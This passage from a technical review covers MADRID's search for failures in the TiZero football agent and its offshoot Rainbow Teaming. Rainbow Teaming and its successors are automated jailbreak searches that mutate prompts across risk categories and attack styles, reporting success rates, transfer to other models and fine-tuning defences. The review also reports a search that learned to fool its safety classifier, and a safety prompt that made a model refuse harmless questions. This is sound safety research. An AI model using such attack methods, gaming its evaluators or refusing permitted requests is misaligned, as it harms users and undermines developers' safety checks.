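Each slot keeps the highest estimate it has received, and each estimate comes from only four runs per pairing, so this kind of search collects lucky results along with real mistakes.

Take an invented position from which the reference policy and TiZero each score against TiZero with probability 0.25, and the other team never scores. Neither is better than the other, so the true difference is 0. Let $X$ be the number of runs out of four in which the reference policy scores, and $Y$ the number in which TiZero does. The estimate is $(X-Y)/4$, and the chance that it comes out at 0.5 or more is

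$$P(X - Y \ge 2) = \frac{6885}{65536} \approx 0.105$$

About one such level in ten would therefore look like a serious mistake. Each MADRID run lasted 5,000 iterations. If each iteration tested one level for one reference policy, a cell received about 31 levels on average. The chance that at least one of 31 such levels would show a regret of 0.5 or more is about 97%. If each side scored with probability 0.05 instead, the chance would be about 30%.

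MADRID does not revise a level's stored regret estimate, so a level whose estimate is too high by chance stays in the archive and can keep out a later one with higher true regret. Replaying the stored levels would give an unbiased estimate, but Samvelyan and colleagues do not report doing this, nor does Samvelyan in the thesis. In the thesis, Samvelyan attributes the goalless runs on stored levels mostly to chance in the game, which suggests that the same level often gives different results.

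Luck is unlikely to explain all of MADRID's results, because the baseline that drew levels from scratch also kept the highest of its noisy estimates, and MADRID still beat it. Some of the mistakes are also obvious from watching the play, such as TiZero shooting at its own goal.

A simple control, running the search with TiZero itself as the reference policy, would help separate the two. Both terms of the formula would then have the same expected value on every level, so any regret in the archive would come from chance. The last checkpoints come close to this control because TiZero's strength levelled off late in training, yet later checkpoints gave higher regret estimates than earlier ones. They may play better than the final team in some positions, but the paper reports no control that would show how much of the difference is real.

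### Unusual positions and unusual opponents

MADRID places players without checking whether the arrangement could arise in a match. A random position might put half a team behind the opposing defence, which seldom happens in normal play. Lin and colleagues varied the starting positions when training TiZero, but they did so by moving the players and ball closer to the goal and opening with a few random actions. A mistake found by MADRID might regularly worsen TiZero's goal difference, or it might depend on a position that never comes up. Comparing the stored levels with positions from recorded matches would help to tell which, but the paper doesn't do this.

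Attacks on game-playing agents can avoid this problem by changing the opponent instead of the starting position. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. These opponents won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings by getting it to make serious blunders, although amateur players can beat them easily. Human experts learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help, and it also worked against other strong Go programs.

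These blunders occur in complete games, so an opponent can exploit the weakness. The attack requires training a new opponent against the target, whereas MADRID uses existing policies. MADRID is also designed to find many different mistakes, each with an example of better play from the same position.

Samvelyan and colleagues call MADRID "fast" relative to attacks of this kind, but they give no measured comparison. One run took about 8.5 days on one GPU and ten CPUs. The paper describes three runs for each of the 51 reference policies. If all these runs were separate, the full search took about 1,300 GPU-days, compared with 90 for training TiZero, though on older GPUs. It used fewer CPU-days, about 13,000 compared with 36,000. A tester with less computing power could use fewer reference policies, but might miss mistakes that only the others reveal.

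The study tests only TiZero, so it doesn't show how well the method works on other agents. Samvelyan and colleagues did not retrain TiZero on the levels they found, and they name this as future work. In Go, KataGo's central weakness remained in versions that had trained against the attack, so retraining may help TiZero only to a limited extent.

### Later searches for varied failures

MADRID's archive guarantees variety in the ball's position, but two cells may hold the same mistake at opposite ends of the pitch. Later methods measure variety in other ways. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) searches for tests that are both likely to cause a failure and different from one another. It found up to 83% more unique failures in a self-driving car, and up to 40% more in a parking agent, than an earlier tool that only maximised failures. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned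 model to predict which tests will fail, then confirms the failures in the simulator. Its evaluation counts distinct failure behaviours, so slight variations on one failure do not inflate the total.

Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025) criticise MADRID and similar methods for improving only one side of a contest in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*. Their algorithm alternates between two armies in a battle simulator, evolving a varied set of strategies for one army against a selection of the other's strategies. In one of three runs, one army came to target enemy archers more often, and the other responded by healing its archers more. A search against a fixed target cannot produce such a response, although it suits a tester examining one finished agent. Anne and colleagues also used the same random seed for every battle. This removes the kind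 of lucky estimates that MADRID can store, but a strategy might then succeed only with that seed.

A method for robots includes the step that MADRID left for future work. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The method, Q-DEG, changes the placement of objects, the lighting, the background and the camera angle in simulated pick-and-place tasks. It sorts these environments into an archive by the model's internal activity at the start of the task, so different cells hold scenes that the model processes differently.

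Q-DEG runs the robot four times in each environment and treats the environment as solvable if at least one attempt succeeds, so it needs no reference policies. This excludes impossible environments, but also solvable ones where the robot fails all four times. MADRID can keep a position where TiZero always fails, as long as a reference policy does better.

Zhao and colleagues then retrained each robot model on its own successful attempts, holding out 20% of the environments for testing. They compared Q-DEG with random changes and with a search that looked for failures without regard to variety. The table gives average success rates over the ordinary tasks and the held-out environments from all three methods.

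| Robot model | Before retraining | Random changes | Failures only | Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 52.2% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.4% | 70.1% | 64.8% | 79.2% |
| π0.5 | 67.2% | 68.7% | 79.1% | 80.9% |

Q-DEG had the highest average for every model, but the benefit varied widely. On the held-out environments from its own search, π0.5 rose from 38.0% to 81.8%, while π0-FAST rose only from 54.8% to 56.1%. Retraining also made all three models slightly worse at the ordinary tasks. π0-FAST dropped the most, from 96.8% to 89.6%.

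## How did MADRID lead to Rainbow Teaming for language models?

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but some wordings of a request still get a harmful answer. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find such weaknesses. As with TiZero, a tester wants to find many different failures rather than copies of one. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues took up this problem in *Rainbow Teaming*, which first appeared in February 2024. They write that they took "direct inspiration" from MADRID, and Samvelyan presents the work in the thesis as an extension of MADRID's approach to language models.

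| Part of the search | MADRID | Rainbow Teaming (safety version) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | TiZero | A chat model, such as Llama 2-chat |
| What the search varies | Starting position | Prompt |
| Features that define a cell | Position of the ball | Risk category and attack style |
| Reference policies | 51, each with its own slot in every cell | None |
| Size of the archive | 8,160 slots | 100 cells |
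| Mutation | Random shifts of the players and ball | Rewriting by a language model |
| What wins a place | Higher estimated regret | A more harmful response, according to a judge model |

The risk category is the kind of harm, such as fraud or self-harm, and the attack style is the manner of asking, such as slang or role play. There are ten of each. One round of the search goes as follows:

1. Pick a stored prompt at random and, separately, pick the cell that the new prompt should fill.
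2. Have a language model, the mutator, rewrite the prompt twice, first to fit the cell's risk category and then to fit its attack style.
3. Discard the result if its wording is too close to the original.
4. Send the new prompt to the target.
5. Have the judge compare the target's response with the stored response for that cell, and keep the prompt that drew the more harmful one.

An instruction-tuned Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters served as both mutator and judge.

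Unlike MADRID, Rainbow Teaming picks the target cell before the mutation and relies on the mutator to write a prompt that fits it. The search can therefore concentrate on cells with weak prompts, which it identifies using Llama Guard, a Meta classifier that estimates the probability that a response is unsafe. It can weight each cell by $e^{-F/t}$, where $F$ is this probability for the cell's stored prompt. With the paper's setting of $t = 0.1$, a cell with $F = 0.5$ is about 150 times as likely to be picked as one with $F = 1.0$. The published pseudocode omits the minus sign, which would favour cells with the strongest prompts and contradicts the paper's description.

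### Why a comparison replaced the score

Like MADRID, the first version of Rainbow Teaming ranked candidates by a numerical score. Each prompt's score was a classifier's probability that the response was unsafe. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of AI systems that behaved in unexpected ways, includes Samvelyan's account of what went wrong with this version. The search found strange prompts that fooled the classifier as well as the target. The classifier began to label safe responses as unsafe, so the archive filled with prompts that did not work.

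A score with a fixed maximum also stops being useful once prompts reach it, because no later prompt can score higher. Samvelyan and colleagues tested this by running one search with the judge and another with Llama Guard's score. The score-based search had the higher success rate when Llama Guard evaluated the results, but the lower one when GPT-4 did. GPT-4 is the fairer evaluator here because the score-based search was maximising Llama Guard's score. The archive from the score-based search also changed little after the scores reached 1.0, while the search with the judge kept finding improvements.

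The judge is also a language model, so a search could in principle find ways to exploit its mistakes. To guard against bias, the judge compares each pair of responses several times, in both orders, and the majority verdict is used. This was less of a concern for MADRID, because the football simulator counts the goals.

### Does the search still look for regret?

Samvelyan and colleagues write that the fitness score "coincides with regret", because a high score implies that some other prompt gets a less harmful response. This reasoning doesn't fit the definition of regret, which compares the target with a better policy in the same situation. The judge compares one model's responses to two different prompts, and a safe response to an easy prompt doesn't show that the model could have done better on a hard one.

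There is a better argument for the claim. Let $u(x, y)$ be the safety of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $y_T$ be the target's response. The target's regret is then

$$\max_y u(x, y) - u(x, y_T)$$

A model can always refuse, and a refusal is about the safest possible response. The first term is therefore roughly the same for every prompt, so the prompt with the most harmful response also has the highest regret. For the same reason, the safety version doesn't need reference policies. MADRID uses them to distinguish a mistake from a hopeless position, but a model can succeed on any prompt if refusing always counts as success.

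The argument depends on ignoring helpfulness. By this measure, a model that refused every request would have no regret. In the paper's tests, an older system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that stressed safety cut the attack success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B from 92% to 51%. But it also made the model refuse some harmless questions, and the model's developers had already dropped it for that reason.

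A version of Rainbow Teaming for trivia questions is closer to MADRID. The target, Llama 2-chat 7B, and the larger Llama 2-chat 70B answer the same question, so the larger model acts as a reference policy. The judge checks whether the question is factual and whether the larger model's answer is better. If both are true, the question enters the archive with a score of 1. A question that fails either condition can only fill an empty cell, with a score of 0.1, and later questions can be derived from it.

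This search filled 97% of its archive, with an average score of 0.91. A baseline that wrote each question from scratch filled 90%, with an average of 0.79. However, the judge had no answer key, so the accuracy of the scores depends on how well it could answer the questions itself.

### What the search found in 2024

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the stored prompts drew unsafe responses from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, with GPT-4 as the evaluator. The rate was 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. It was at least 90% for the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2-chat, so larger size gave little protection. These rates are for the best prompts from a long search and don't measure the risk in ordinary use. Each iteration produced at least 16 candidates, so the search generated at least 32,000 prompts to fill 100 cells.

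Samvelyan and colleagues also reran the stored prompts, collecting four new responses to each. A prompt passed if Llama Guard classified at least one response as unsafe. Between 90% and 96% of the prompts passed. The test is lenient, because a prompt that works only half the time would pass with probability $1 - 0.5^4$, or about 94%.

The measured success rate also depends on the evaluator. Four of the authors labelled 100 responses by hand and found 70% unsafe, between GPT-4's 66% and Llama Guard's 77%, so the rates were similar for general harm. Evaluators differed far more when the task was to elicit 100 specific behaviours listed in the JailbreakBench benchmark. Out of 1,000 prompts, Llama Guard counted 66 successes and the benchmark's classifier counted 8. In a cybersecurity version, the search used an automatic evaluator to select prompts. That evaluator rated every stored prompt a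 success, but human experts accepted only 80% to 94%.

Two ablations on Llama 2-chat 7B had lower success rates than the full method. In one, the mutator wrote every prompt from scratch instead of rewriting earlier ones. In the other, it could rewrite a prompt only for the cell it was already in. Reusing earlier prompts and carrying them into new cells therefore both help. The first result matches MADRID's, where mutating stored positions worked better than drawing new ones.

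The grid alone did not keep the prompts varied. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the filter for similar wording, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the search reused effective prompts in many cells. Self-BLEU, a measure of how much the prompts' wording overlaps, rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

On average, prompts kept about half their success rate when moved to another model. They transferred better from safer models to less safe ones. Those found on Llama 3-Instruct 8B worked 82% of the time on Mistral 7B, compared with 10% in the other direction. They also worked 66% of the time on GPT-4o, which the search had never queried.

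### Why did fine-tuning look better on old prompts than on new ones?

Samvelyan and colleagues also trained the target on its failures, a step that MADRID left for future work. They ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, which gave 1,500 prompts. They fine-tuned the model on safe refusals to 1,200 of these and held out the other 300 for testing. By GPT-4's evaluation, the attack success rate on the held-out prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. The model's scores on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point.

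They then ran the search again, this time against the fine-tuned model, and the success rate came to 39%.

The held-out prompts, like the training prompts, came from searches against the original model. The 0.3% success rate shows that the fine-tuned model had learned to refuse familiar kinds of attack. Success on these prompts would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because the search had selected them for working on the original model. The new search could adapt to whatever weaknesses remained, so a developer who tested only on old attacks would have greatly overestimated the model's safety against an attacker who keeps searching.

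The drop from 92% to 39% is a fairer measure of the improvement because both searches ran for 2,000 iterations, but a longer search or one with other attack styles might find more attacks. Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds of searching and fine-tuning to make the model more robust, but completed only one round.

### Use at Meta and known limits

According to Samvelyan's thesis, developers used Rainbow Teaming to evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models from version 3.1 onwards. The thesis gives no figures for the method's effect on these models.

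Samvelyan and colleagues name three main limits of Rainbow Teaming: people must choose the categories in advance, each cell holds only one prompt, and the search needs a lot of computing power. A run of 2,000 iterations made 14,000 batched calls to language models and typically took about two days on a large GPU cluster. They add that these computing demands, and the difficulty of aiming the search at one specific harm, make the method less attractive for misuse.

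### What later methods changed

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removed the limit of one prompt per cell. It writes several candidates at a time and stores every one that scores above a threshold. Against Ministral 8B, it collected about 10,400 different prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. Comparing each candidate with every stored prompt would be slow, so the method went back to scoring each candidate with a classifier.

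With only the top-scoring prompt from each cell, RainbowPlus reached a success rate of 95.6% on one set of starting prompts, compared with 54.4% for Rainbow Teaming. However, the classifier that guided the search and the one that measured success were both Llama Guard 3 models. The original score-based search did well when evaluated with Llama Guard but worse with GPT-4, so part of RainbowPlus's advantage could come from exploiting the classifier.

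Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, replaced the general-purpose mutator with four small language models, each trained to write attacks in particular styles. Their grid has 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles. They also checked which cell each prompt belonged in, rather than assuming it matched the instructions used to generate it. The table shows the share of cells each method filled. It includes Ruby Teaming, a 2024 variant of Rainbow Teaming that adds a memory of successful attacks.

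| Target | Rainbow Teaming | Ruby Teaming | Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 58% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 54% | 98% |

Rainbow Teaming aims a prompt at every cell, so its low coverage suggests that many of its prompts did not fit the cells they were written for. On Qwen2.5 7B, the average score in a filled cell was about 0.85 for Rainbow Teaming and 0.86 for the new method, so the new method's advantage there came from filling more cells. The new method still led when a different model sorted the prompts by style, but Wang and colleagues kept the original safety scores in that check. Prompts that the new method found on Gemma 2 9B also transferred better to GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat than prompts from the competing methods tested.

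Two papers from 2026 used this kind of search to compare models. In *Manifold of Failure*, MAP-Elites found failures in 93.9% of the cells it filled for Llama 3 8B. On GPT-5-Mini, neither MAP-Elites nor the competing attacks exceeded the failure threshold, even with 15,000 queries. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* applied a similar search to successive versions of Google's Gemma and found that safety did not improve steadily. It used the same judge model to guide the search and to measure success. This keeps the scores consistent across versions, but any error by the judge that the search exploits also affects the final result.

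*T-MAP* (2026) extends the grid of risks and styles to agents, whose actions can do harm as well as their text. Its search uses the agent's sequence of actions and distinguishes partly completed attacks from fully completed ones. Methods that learned only from their own earlier attempts or from a single cell had little success, which is consistent with Rainbow Teaming's ablations.

*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) replaced the grid with "species", groups of similar prompts, to avoid choosing categories in advance. It tested two measures of similarity and two ways of forming groups, with ten runs of 2,000 evaluations for each combination. In every combination, the highest-scoring prompts became less varied as the search went on, and having more species did not reliably prevent this. With one measure of similarity, a search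 could score as well as any other even when most of its best prompts were variants of a few starting topics.
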